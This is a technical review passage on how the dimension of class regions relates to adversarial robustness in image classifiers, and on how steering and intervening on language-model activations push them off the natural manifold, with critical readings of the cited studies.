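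Salvatore and colleagues explain the link between dimension and distance with a simple model. They replace the class region with a d-dimensional ellipsoid whose centre is a random point of the input space. Each coordinate of the difference between a random image and the centre has variance 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6. The ellipsoid has no extent in D − d directions, so there the whole difference remains. In the other d directions, only the part of the difference that reaches beyond the ellipsoid counts. The average squared distance is then about

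(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's semi-axes.

With D = 3,072, the first term is about 509 for d = 20 and 2 for d = 3,060. In a simulation with semi-axes between 6 and 30, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. The first term explains the 500 but not the 50. These semi-axes give an R of about 19.3, so the second term adds about 11 at d = 3,060, for a total of 13.

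The remaining difference arises because the formula approximates the ellipsoid as a sphere of radius R. The ellipsoid's short axes make it further from a random point than that sphere. Solving for the nearest point of a full-dimensional ellipsoid with these axes gives a squared distance of about 52, which agrees with the simulation. For high-dimensional regions, the distance therefore depends mostly on the region's shape and hardly at all on how many dimensions it lacks.

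Real attacks are also much shorter than these distances. The unrestricted CIFAR-10 attacks of Shamir and colleagues averaged 0.30 in length, or 0.09 when squared. The first term would be that small only if D − d were about 0.5, less than one missing dimension.

### Dimension in the strict sense

Strictly speaking, a class region has the full dimension of the input space. The probability p(c | x) is continuous in standard networks, so an input with a probability above 0.9 can be moved slightly in any direction and stay in the region. The same holds for robust networks, since the tube in which Khoury and Hadfield-Menell require correct answers has full dimension. D − d is therefore zero for all 18 networks, so the first term of the formula can't explain the differences between them.

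The participation ratio measures effective dimension, meaning how evenly the samples spread over the available directions, but not how far they spread. Imperceptible noise around a single photograph has a participation ratio of 3,072, although it occupies almost none of the space.

Salvatore and colleagues argue that volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so networks must assign exponentially many more inputs to a class than people do. But the ten class regions of a CIFAR-10 network can't overlap, because an input can't have two class probabilities above 0.9. On average, each region therefore fills at most a tenth of the input space, even if all ten have a participation ratio of 3,060, which weakens the inference from dimension to volume.

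The comparison with people has a similar problem, because the figure of 10 describes a collection of photographs, whereas the network's figure describes every input it would accept. People also accept many images that no camera would produce. Suppose we shrink CIFAR-10 photographs of cats to a quarter of their area and fill the rest of each image with random pixels. If the colour values in the photographs have a variance of about 0.06, the resulting images have a participation ratio of about 250, the same as for the most robust networks. If a person can still make out the cats, that person's class region has at least a comparable effective dimension.

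Faint noise over the whole image affects this measure less. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raises the ratio of the original photographs only from 10 to about 14. The nearest-neighbour method is more sensitive to noise. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) reports that it greatly overestimated the dimension of noisy artificial data.

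### Dimensions left over from the starting noise

The estimates for ordinary networks also depend on where the sampling starts. In these networks, gradient ascent hardly changes the noise before the probability passes 0.9, so the samples keep almost all the variance of the noise. A very large sample of pure noise has a participation ratio of 3,072. As Chun and colleagues show, smaller samples tend to give lower ratios. For N samples of noise in D dimensions, the expected value is about

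1 / (1/D + 1/N).

For a million samples, the formula gives 3,063, almost the same as the ordinary network's 3,060. For full-size images, it gives about 131,000, close to the figures for CLIP and the ResNet-50. The nearest-neighbour estimate for a million CIFAR-sized noise images should be roughly 450 to 500, also close to the network's value. So nearly all of the measured dimension could come from the noise.

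The appendices to Salvatore and colleagues' paper contain further evidence of leftover noise. For ordinary networks, the variances of the samples along their principal components cluster tightly around 0.1, close to the starting noise's variance of 1/12, or about 0.083. The samples are also equally strong at fine and coarse scales, like white noise, whereas photographs are much stronger at coarse scales. Leftover noise would also explain why a meaningless prompt gives CLIP a region of the same dimension as a meaningful one.

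If the sampling started from photographs and changed them as little as it changed the noise, the same region of the same network would have a participation ratio of about 10. In one experiment, Salvatore and colleagues moved photographs from the other nine CIFAR-10 classes into each network's "truck" region, but they did this to check distances, not dimensions. Across networks, the distances from photographs closely followed those from noise and were slightly shorter. Distance from noise is therefore a reasonable stand-in for distance from photographs, at least for this class.

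However, neither distance determines robust accuracy. A squared distance of 600 is a length of about 24, while the usual 8/255 limit allows at most 1.7. Attacks within that limit still succeed on many images, even against the most robust networks. An attack only has to make some other class the most probable, whereas this experiment requires 90% confidence in a chosen class. Gradient ascent also doesn't look for the nearest point of the region, so the measured distances are upper bounds on the distance to it.

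### Measuring a region with random slices

An earlier method, from *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), does not rely on the spread of the samples. It takes a random flat slice of the input space through a training image and searches the slice for inputs of a different class. Two flat subspaces generally meet if their dimensions add up to at least D, the dimension of the input space. For example, two lines usually cross in a plane but miss each other in a room. So if a slice needs n dimensions to meet a class region reliably, the region behaves like a set of dimension D − n.

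In an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, slices with fewer than 72 dimensions were enough to reach a probability of 50% for any class. The estimated dimension of every class region was therefore above 3,000. Starting the search from other kinds of images made no difference. These dimension estimates are better evidence for widespread class regions than the participation ratio, because starting noise can't produce them.

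But sensitivity alone can produce a high dimension by this measure. If the score is nearly linear, an attack confined to a random n-dimensional slice must be √(D/n) times as long as an unrestricted one. *How Many Dimensions Are Required To Find an Adversarial Example* (2023) found that the success of confined Euclidean attacks follows this scaling. If an unrestricted attack needs a length of 0.30, one confined to a 48-dimensional slice would need a length of about 2.4. The search by Fort and colleagues did not limit length, so a steep score makes a class region easy to reach from almost any slice.

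Fort and colleagues also found the opposite relation between dimension and robustness. Across many networks trained with different settings, those with higher-dimensional class regions were more robust to random noise and to 15 kinds of image corruption. Larger training sets and wider networks gave higher dimensions, and training on random labels gave lower ones.

The two studies measured different kinds of robustness. A network can handle noise and corruption better without resisting deliberate attacks, and the 2022 experiments did not compare adversarially trained networks. Still, lower dimension does not always mean greater robustness.

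### What could lie behind the correlation

Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks cannot become robust unless the dimension of their class regions falls to that of human concepts. Their evidence is a correlation across networks that also differ in other ways, including confidence. Robust networks typically assign probabilities of 60% to 70% to the test images they classify correctly, while ordinary networks often assign at least 95%. A threshold of 90% therefore excludes a typical test image from a robust network's class region but includes it in an ordinary network's.

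Confidence can change without any change in robustness. Dividing all of a network's class scores by two before converting them to probabilities leaves its decisions the same, so its robust accuracy is also the same. But with two classes, the winning class now needs an original lead of 4.4 instead of 2.2 to reach 90% probability, which makes the class region smaller. Repeating the measurements after adjusting every network to the same typical confidence would show how much of the trend comes from differences in confidence.

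For some networks, mostly the more robust ones, Salvatore and colleagues had to add noise or momentum to the gradient steps used for sampling. They could not complete the sampling for one class in each of two networks. When they varied the sample size on CIFAR-10, the participation ratios levelled off by a million samples. The nearest-neighbour estimates were still rising, but the order of the networks stayed the same.

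Robustness could also cause the lower dimension. A less sensitive network has to change the noise more to reach 90% confidence, so its samples keep less of the original noise. But larger changes don't necessarily lower the dimension. In a linear classifier, gradient ascent moves every noise image in the same direction until it reaches 90% confidence. Apart from the effect of limits on pixel values, the samples lose variance only in that direction, so the participation ratio is 3,071 however far they move. The ratio can fall to 250 only if gradient ascent concentrates the variance in a limited number of patterns, which is a real difference between robust and ordinary networks.

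Perceptually aligned gradients could produce such patterns, because repeated steps along them would turn noise into something like a picture and reduce the dimension of the samples. Smith and colleagues report that the gradients used in their reconstruction attacks generally have more recognisable structure in more robust networks. They also cite evidence that training a network to have perceptually aligned gradients can itself make it more robust. If this explanation is right, the lower dimension is a by-product of the gradients and need not cause robustness.

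Lower dimension does not align the samples much better with the directions in which photographs vary. Salvatore and colleagues compared the main principal components of the samples with those of photographs. Even in the most robust networks, the two sets of directions aligned only slightly better than chance.

### Robust networks and human categories

The recognisable horses and dogs suggest that robust networks share some human categories. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this on ImageNet networks with pictures that contain object-like shapes. They adjusted the inputs of an image generator until one robust network confidently classified the picture as one class, such as a lion, and another classified it as a different class, such as a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two classes for 1,008 pictures,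 with ten judgements per picture.

On pictures designed to make two networks disagree, the four networks agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The average had to be 50%, because the two networks give opposite answers and exactly one of them matches the person's choice. None of the four was clearly closer to people than the others, but the figures don't measure how far they all are from human judgement.

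Reznik and colleagues ran a better test on another 17 robust networks, which they had not used to make the pictures. These networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The networks' agreement with people did not rise significantly with robust accuracy. Reznik and colleagues explain that adversarial training constrains a network only within a small distance of natural images and does not directly guide where class boundaries should lie beyond that distance. Samples that start from noise also come from this unconstrained part of the space.

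### Large class regions and normal directions

A class region can extend through nearly the whole input space without making the network sensitive off the data manifold. Suppose the data lie in a flat subspace and the network's output never changes when the input moves normal to it. If a point in the subspace belongs to the "cat" region, so does every point reached from it by moving in a normal direction. The region then extends as far as possible in every normal direction, and its effective dimension is close to D.

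The best boundary for PLANES is a similar example. It divides the space into two halves, so each class's region has the highest possible dimension, yet the classifier is as robust as the data allow. High-dimensional class regions therefore do not by themselves make a classifier fragile.

An ordinary CIFAR-10 network is fragile because the regions of different classes all come close to the same inputs. From a typical photograph or noise image, gradient ascent can reach a chosen class after a short step. If the probability of that class rises from nearly 0 to 0.9 over a step of length δ, its average slope along the step is about 0.9/δ. Nearly all directions at a photograph are normal to the data manifold, so much of this slope can lie in those directions, as it did in the attacks of Shamir and colleagues. Paiton and colleagues' finding that the decision boundary is close to images in at least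 50 directions is consistent with this explanation.

A low-dimensional class region does not guarantee low sensitivity either. If the region stays close to the photographs, the network's confidence must fall when an input leaves the manifold. When the region is very thin, a tiny step normal to the manifold is enough to make the network unsure or change its answer.

For a network to be robust, a class region only has to be as thick as the attack limit, and this thickness hardly affects the region's effective dimension. Adding random changes of up to 8/255 to each colour value of the CIFAR-10 photographs in one class adds only about 1 to a total variance of about 185, so their participation ratio stays near 10. A robust network could therefore have class regions with an effective dimension of 10 or of 3,000. Its robustness depends on the distance from each photograph to the nearest input that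 the network assigns to another class, which the participation ratio does not measure.

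## Hidden activations of language models pushed away from those that text produces

Researchers who study language models often change the hidden activations directly instead of changing the input. This lets them move the activations in any direction, including ones that no text would produce. Small random changes tend to have little effect on the output, but large or well-chosen ones can alter it completely.

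A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of activations for each one. Every layer computes an update and adds it to the vector, and after the last layer the model turns the final vector into probabilities for the next token. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small model used in several experiments below, the vector has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers. In this section, the vectors that real text produces at a given layer, called natural activations, take the place of the data manifold.

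Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by replacing an activation h with

h + mv,

where v is a fixed direction and m is the strength. Researchers often take v to be the difference between the average activations for two sets of texts, such as polite and rude ones. Adding it while the model writes tends to make the text more polite. But nothing guarantees that h + mv is an activation that any text could produce.

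### Circles through an activation

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, studied the space around natural activations by moving along circles. Take an activation x of length r and a direction u of length 1 perpendicular to it. The points

x cos θ + r u sin θ

form a circle around the origin that passes through x at θ = 0 and through −x at 180 degrees. All of these points have the same length. On a straight line the far points would be very long, and many models normalise an activation before computing its update, so the update would barely change them.

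Finlayson and colleagues passed each circle through one or more layers and measured norm growth and speed. Norm growth is the vector's length after the layers divided by its length before. Speed is the distance the output moves per unit of angle, which reflects the model's sensitivity in the direction of the circle. In many of the tests they removed all the earlier text except a marker at the start, so those results mostly reflect the feedforward layers, which process each token separately, rather than attention, which combines information from different tokens. The growth pattern looked similar with the full text.

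In Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B, natural activations lie in a region of modest norm growth, with much higher growth on both sides. At several layers, growth has a small peak within this region, at the natural activations themselves. To test whether this pattern was specific to natural activations, Finlayson and colleagues made three kinds of synthetic activations. Some had random directions and realistic lengths. Others were shuffled, with each coordinate taken from a different natural activation. The most realistic were drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as natural activations.

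The random directions fell outside the valley. The other two kinds fell inside it but usually missed the small peak, and their norms shrank at many layers. A threshold on norm growth was often enough to distinguish these two kinds from natural activations. The table shows the results for the normally distributed activations as AUROC, the probability that the measure correctly ranks a random natural activation against a random synthetic one, where chance is 0.5.

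| Model | Norm growth, best layer | Norm growth, worst layer reported | Barrier between two activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.983 | 0.555 | 0.963 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.997 | 0.618 | 0.984 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.965 | 0.478 | 0.938 |

The best layers separate the two kinds of activations very well. Picking the best layers inflates this result only a little, because there are 128 activations of each kind. But the separation nearly disappears in the last layers of Llama and Qwen, and in Qwen it is also weak at some early and middle layers.

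The shrinkage is surprising because a random update would almost always lengthen the activation. If a layer adds an update 0.3 times as long as the activation in a random direction, the two are nearly perpendicular and the length grows by about 4%. For an update of that size to shrink the activation, it must have a cosine below −0.15 with the activation, which is almost ten standard deviations below the mean for random directions in 4,096 dimensions. The layers must therefore be subtracting part of the synthetic activation.

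They may be subtracting an unnatural mixture of features. Adding up small random multiples of each sampled natural activation's deviation from the mean can produce a normally distributed activation. Such a vector contains a little of every sample's features, whereas a real token probably involves relatively few features at a time. A model that stores its features in superposition would benefit from suppressing faint mixtures of many of them.

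The last column of the table comes from circles through two activations. With natural activations, the speed was low near each one and high in between, so the layers pushed the two apart. Synthetic pairs usually lacked this high-speed barrier. Finlayson and colleagues describe the low-speed regions as basins that attract activations. Low speed means that the layers are less sensitive to a small change there than to one farther along the circle, but not necessarily that they shrink the change. If the layers compress differences near each activation but keep the two outputs far apart, they must stretch differences in between, just as a collapsed classifier must change its score steeply somewhere between the classes.

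### How later layers treat a small change

If layers correct unnatural activations, the correction should build up with depth. Finlayson and colleagues inserted synthetic activations at various layers of Llama and tracked how their norms grew. The norm growth gradually approached that of natural activations. For random directions, norm growth started very high, dropped to a low value, and then approached the natural curve.

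Dilution could explain part of this. Each layer adds its own output, and natural activations get longer as they pass through the model, so the inserted vector becomes a smaller share of the total. Dilution alone would not shrink the vectors, so the shrinkage is better evidence of correction than the later convergence is. Neither result shows that the model recovers the right activation. A synthetic vector has no original to recover, and a perturbed one could drift into a natural region that represents something quite different from the text.

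Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated an activation at layer 2 towards a chosen direction without changing its length, and measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved. Small rotations had almost no effect, a pattern known as an activation plateau.

Where the plateau ended depended on the direction. Some of the directions probably correspond to features of the model, such as the average difference between sentences with "he" and the same sentences with "she". Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim compared these with mixtures of two such directions. Let s₁ and s₂ be the two components of a perturbation, each as a fraction of the amount needed to leave the plateau in that direction alone. The edge of the plateau closely followed the curve

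s₁^p + s₂^p = 1.

A mixture works as well as a pure direction if p is 2, but has to be longer if p is larger. In Gemma-2-9B, p averaged 2.42 for differences between sentences, but only 2.03 for random directions and for principal components. Five other models also had averages above 2 for sentence differences.

With p = 2.4, an equal mixture of two directions has to be only 6% longer than a pure one. But if the same rule held for k directions, an equal mixture would have to be k^(1/2 − 1/p) times as long as a pure one, which is twice as long for 4,096 directions. The true value of p may also be higher, because directions estimated from sentences are probably tilted away from the model's features, which would lower the estimate. In a small artificial network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4, and it fell towards 2 as the test directions tilted away from the features.

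These values describe the edge of the plateau, where changes are fairly large. For very small changes, the Jacobian determines a smooth network's response, which normally gives p = 2 whatever the features are. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also point out that plateaus might arise because the model maps small off-manifold changes back to a manifold of natural activations, rather than because it corrects specific features. Their experiments do not rule this out.

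### Steering from English to Chinese

Steering works despite this damping, and Finlayson and colleagues suggest that it works by moving an activation from one basin to another. They tested this by steering between languages, where the script of the next token shows whether the steering succeeded. They averaged Llama 3.1 8B's layer 16 activations over Wikipedia articles in English, Chinese and Greek, and used the differences between the averages as steering directions.

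Maps of speed along these directions showed three basins. Each language's activations lay in their own basin, and the English basin was the largest. Along the direction from English to Chinese, the model's most likely next token was usually English in the first basin and Chinese in the second.

A fixed steering vector may therefore stop short of the Chinese basin for one token and overshoot it for another. Finlayson and colleagues chose a strength for each token that put the activation at the point of lowest speed in the neighbouring basin. The table compares this method with a fixed strength and with the best possible strength for each token, showing how often the model's most probable next token was Chinese or clearly non-Chinese. The remaining predictions were neutral tokens, such as punctuation.

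| Steering strength | Chinese, Wikipedia | Non-Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, other web text | Non-Chinese, other web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain difference of averages | 59.2% | 17.2% | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| Fixed, tuned on 1,000 tokens | 68.1% | 11.2% | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Set by the basin | 69.1% | 10.6% | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Best possible for each token | 79.1% | 4.4% | 82.4% | 3.9% |

Most of the improvement over the plain difference comes from tuning one fixed strength. On Wikipedia, the basin method closes only about a tenth of the remaining gap to the lowest possible share of non-Chinese tokens, but it closes more than a third on other web text, which is unlike the articles used for tuning.

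Finlayson and colleagues conclude that basins play an active part in the model's computation. A stricter test would also try a rule that sets the steering strength for each token without using basins, for example by moving every activation to the average Chinese position along the steering direction. If that rule did just as well, the benefit would come from adjusting the strength for each token rather than from the geometry. The experiment also scores only the script of one token, so we can't tell from it whether the model goes on to write sensible Chinese.

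### Stronger steering and worse output

Strong steering often makes a model's text incoherent or irrelevant. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, explain this as a consequence of leaving the activation manifold. They measured steering with pairs of answers to the same question, one that expresses a concept and one that expresses its opposite. If the model gives the two answers probabilities P₁ and P₂, the preference is log(P₁/P₂), and the utility is

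log((P₁ + P₂) / (1 − P₁ − P₂)).

Preference measures which answer the model favours, and utility is meant to measure whether the model still gives a sensible answer. In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, preference rose roughly in proportion to the steering strength m at first, then flattened. Utility was highest near m = 0 and fell in both directions. Small changes to the models' weights produced curves of the same shape.

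Xu and colleagues assume that the later layers process an activation less reliably the farther it is from the manifold. They represent this by a validity factor

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)²/L)^(−q),

with separate constants for positive and negative m. They model preference as (αm + β)D(m) + b and utility as βD(m) + b, with constants α, β and b fitted separately for each. Take m₀ = 0, L = 100, q = 1, α = 1 and β = b = 0. The preference is then 1.9 at m = 2, reaches its maximum of 5 at m = 10, and falls back to 3 at m = 30. Steering moves the activation in the desired direction throughout, but the loss of validity eventually outweighs the gain.

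The fitted curves explained more than 95% of the variation in most settings. This is weaker support for a manifold than it seems, because the curves are smooth and the preference formula has up to nine adjustable constants. Xu and colleagues did not measure any activation's distance from the manifold, so D(m) describes a decline without identifying its cause. The formula also matches the manifold explanation imperfectly, because if m₀ is not zero, validity is highest at a steered activation rather than at the natural one where steering began.

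Normalisation could produce similar curves. When m is very large, h + mv points almost exactly along v regardless of the text, and normalisation in the next layer removes the extra length. The model then loses nearly all information about the question, and increasing m further changes little. Utility as defined here also falls whenever the model shifts probability to a third answer, even a good one. The measurements still establish that strong steering makes the matched answers less likely as a pair, which a test of preference alone would not detect.

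### Straight and curved paths

A better test of the manifold explanation compares two routes between the same natural activations, one straight and one that follows the natural activations in between. *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison using lists of random numbers. Given about 100 numbers drawn from a normal distribution, Llama-3.2-1B produces a prediction for the next number that has nearly the right mean and spread. When the standard deviation is fixed at 100 and the mean varies from 300 to 700, the activations form a smooth curve.

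Sarfati and colleagues then steered activations from a mean of 300 towards a mean of 500. When they steered along the straight line between the activations for means of 300 and 700, the predicted distribution became much too wide by the time its mean reached 500. When they steered along the fitted curve, the spread stayed close to 100.

Curvature alone does not guarantee this widening. The experiment steered last-layer activations, and the step from these to the next-token scores is linear apart from normalisation, so the scores halfway along the line are roughly the average of the scores at its ends. If the distributions at both ends were exactly normal with a standard deviation of 100, averaging their scores would give a normal distribution with mean 500 and the same standard deviation. The widening probably depends on how the model scores numbers far from the mean.

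Natural text can also produce activations for wide predictions. In another experiment, Sarfati and colleagues switched the mean of the list from 300 to 700 partway through, and the model's prediction widened and took about 300 tokens to narrow again, without any intervention. The straight path may therefore leave the curve for a spread of 100 while staying near the larger set of natural activations, though it still causes a side effect that the experimenter did not want.

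In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?". They averaged the layer 28 activations for each possible answer, then fitted a curve through the averages. The averages for weekdays form a loop, with Monday between Sunday and Tuesday.

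If the loop were a circle of radius 1 with evenly spaced days, the straight line from Monday to Thursday would pass within 0.22 of the centre. The point closest to the centre would be 0.81 from Tuesday and Wednesday, 0.97 from Monday and Thursday, and 1.22 from the farthest day, so no answer would stand out. Straight-line steering often made probability jump between answers that are not neighbours, which Wurgaft and colleagues call teleportation. Steering along the curve moved probability through the intermediate answers in order.

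They measured how unnatural the outputs were by fitting a second curve to the model's ordinary output probabilities and adding up the distance from it along each path. The table also shows how strongly distances between activations correlate with distances along the output curve.

| Task | Distance from natural outputs, straight path | Distance from natural outputs, curved path | Correlation, straight distances | Correlation, distances along the curve |
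|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.71 | 0.999 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.36 | 0.999 |

Outputs along the straight paths were on average 2.8 times as far from natural outputs as those along the curved paths. Part of the curved paths' advantage is built in, because they pass through or near the average activation for every intermediate answer, where the output should be close to normal. The result shows that the straight paths miss these activations and that their outputs are less natural as a consequence.

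Wurgaft and colleagues also searched for activations that would produce outputs along the natural output curve. The activation curve accounted for 77% of the variation in the paths they found for weekdays and 47% for ages, compared with 42% and 24% for straight paths. But the search covered only the 32 directions in which natural activations vary most. A search over all 4,096 directions might find quite different activations with the same outputs, because a network's response can vary freely in directions normal to the manifold.

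Both groups chose subjects with an obvious order, where researchers can find the intermediate activations by asking the right questions. Nobody has a comparable list of steps between honesty and dishonesty, for example. Wurgaft and colleagues say the approach has yet to be tested on abstract concepts such as persuasion.

### The weakest directions of a layer

In the experiments described so far, researchers changed activations directly. In *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026) instead studied where changes to the input move activations. Vision-language models answer questions about images, and a barely visible change to an image can make them describe something that is not there.

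A layer's weight matrix W stretches some input directions and shrinks others. Its singular vectors are perpendicular directions ranked by how much W stretches them, and each singular value is the stretch factor for one direction. In the three models tested (Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-1.5 and Gemma 3), between 12% and 28% of the weight matrices outside attention had a smallest singular value below 0.001, so they nearly erase any component of the input in that direction.

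Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues measured the share of each activation's squared length that lay in the ten weakest directions. An existing attack, applied to 100 images, increased this share at the matrices where activations enter the feedforward layers, even though the attack does not take singular vectors into account. The share in the ten strongest directions stayed the same or fell. Attention layers did not show this pattern.

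Moving an activation into directions that a layer suppresses does harm, possibly because normalisation keeps the activation's length roughly fixed before it enters a feedforward layer, so a larger component in the suppressed directions leaves less in the others. Suppose the layer's weight matrix W doubles the first coordinate and nearly erases the second. The input (1, 0) gives an output of length 2. The input (0.5, 0.87) has the same length, but three quarters of its squared length is in the direction that W nearly erases, so its output has a length of only about 1. Half of the signal is lost even though W amplifies nothing unusual.

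The increase could also be a by-product of moving activations away from natural ones. Weight decay shrinks a layer's response to directions that its inputs rarely use, so unnatural activations would tend to have more of their length in weak directions regardless of what caused the wrong answer. A comparison on Qwen2.5-VL supports a causal role for the weak directions, because attacks that favoured the weakest directions made the descriptions much worse, while attacks that favoured the strongest had only a minor effect.

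The comparison between models is less convincing, partly because three models are too few to establish a trend. Attacks that favoured weak directions outperformed other attacks by the widest margin on Qwen2.5-VL and the narrowest on Gemma 3. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues attribute this to Qwen2.5-VL having the largest share of matrices with nearly erased directions, but their own count shows a larger share in LLaVA-1.5.

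### Why random changes fade and chosen ones grow

A model can damp almost every change to an activation and still be very sensitive to a few. Suppose a block of layers multiplies changes by 10 in ten directions and by 0.2 in the other 4,086. A random change spreads its length over all the directions, so its typical length afterwards is

√((10 × 10² + 4,086 × 0.2²) / 4,096) ≈ 0.53

times what it was. An experimenter who tries random directions will conclude that the block corrects errors. Someone who picks one of the ten sensitive directions will see a change grow tenfold. Circles with random tangents have the same blind spot, since each is unlikely to point along a sensitive direction.

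Real models are much more sensitive to perturbations in some directions than in others. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found a factor of about 70 between the directions that affected the model least and most, among those they tried, by one measure of the effect on output probabilities.

*Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) compares chosen and random changes of equal length to a language model's activations. For each of 72 altered inputs that the model got wrong, the experimenters subtracted the altered input's activation at layer 54 from the unaltered input's. Adding half of this difference to the altered input's activation corrected 51.4% of the failures. Random changes of the same length corrected 2.8%, and random changes perpendicular to the difference corrected 1.6%.

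The successful change leads from one natural activation towards another, so it need not exploit any weakness off the manifold. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost no random direction leads towards another natural activation. Some chosen changes can therefore have large effects because they carry an activation into a neighbouring basin, and others because the model is sensitive to a direction in which text seldom or never moves activations. We cannot tell which has happened from the size of the effect.

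### What researchers can infer from an intervention

Researchers use interventions to find out how models work. They replace part of an activation and check whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts. If it does, they take this as evidence that the model normally uses that part in the same way. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that this inference assumes the altered activation is one the model could plausibly have had. They tested three common intervention methods, and all three produced activations that diverged from the natural ones.

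Even copying values between natural activations can create an activation outside the set that text produces. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. Grant and colleagues prove that some combination of this kind falls outside the natural set unless the set is a box aligned with the coordinates.

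Leaving the set is harmless for many purposes if the later layers ignore the change. The danger is that it activates what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive for natural activations but affects the output after the intervention. Their example has four activations h₁ to h₄ and three ReLU units:

- max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
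- max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers "A" if the sum of the units is positive. Class A consists of (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), which score 0.25 and 0.5. Class B consists of (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which both score 0. The third unit is zero for all four.

The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this steering vector to either member of class B changes the network's answer to "A". But for (0, 0, 1, 0), the whole score comes from the third unit, which no natural activation uses, so the changed answer doesn't show that the vector captures how the network recognises class A on real data.

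Grant and colleagues note that the effect disappears if one moves the steered activation back to the nearest average of class A activations. That point, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), is also the plain average of the two members of class A. It scores 0, so the network does not assign even the class average to class A. Averages of natural activations can also be unnatural, which is a problem for steering vectors built from averages and for repairs that move an activation back to one.

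A hidden pathway can also go unnoticed until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third class, "C", and a signal from elsewhere in the network that favours it. For natural activations, the signal has to exceed 1.25 to change the answer to "C". After the intervention on (0, 0, 1, 0), it only has to exceed 0.75, because the third unit also contributes to "C". Tests that used only signals below 0.75 would miss this difference.

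Damping can instead hide a component's importance. If removing a component doesn't change the output, the model may not use that component, or later layers may have compensated for its absence. Plateaus also make a small intervention look irrelevant when a larger one in the same direction would change the answer.

Comparing an intervention with random changes of the same length is a useful check, but it is easy to pass because models damp random changes so well. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used a stricter control, the average of differences between randomly paired natural activations. These averages vary in the same directions as real activations but represent no particular concept. Even this control tests only whether a direction's effect differs from the control's, not whether the model reaches the answer through its usual computation.

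To reduce the risk, Grant and colleagues added a penalty that keeps altered activations close to natural ones with the same intended meaning. In an experiment on a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the divergence without making the intervention less accurate. On artificial data, interventions with less divergence also worked better on classes not used to fit them. But even a small change may activate a hidden pathway if it is in a sensitive direction. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) identifies a more basic obstacle to detecting such cases, which is that nobody knows in advance which interventions in a real network succeed for the right reason. There is therefore no reliable set of examples for testing a detector.
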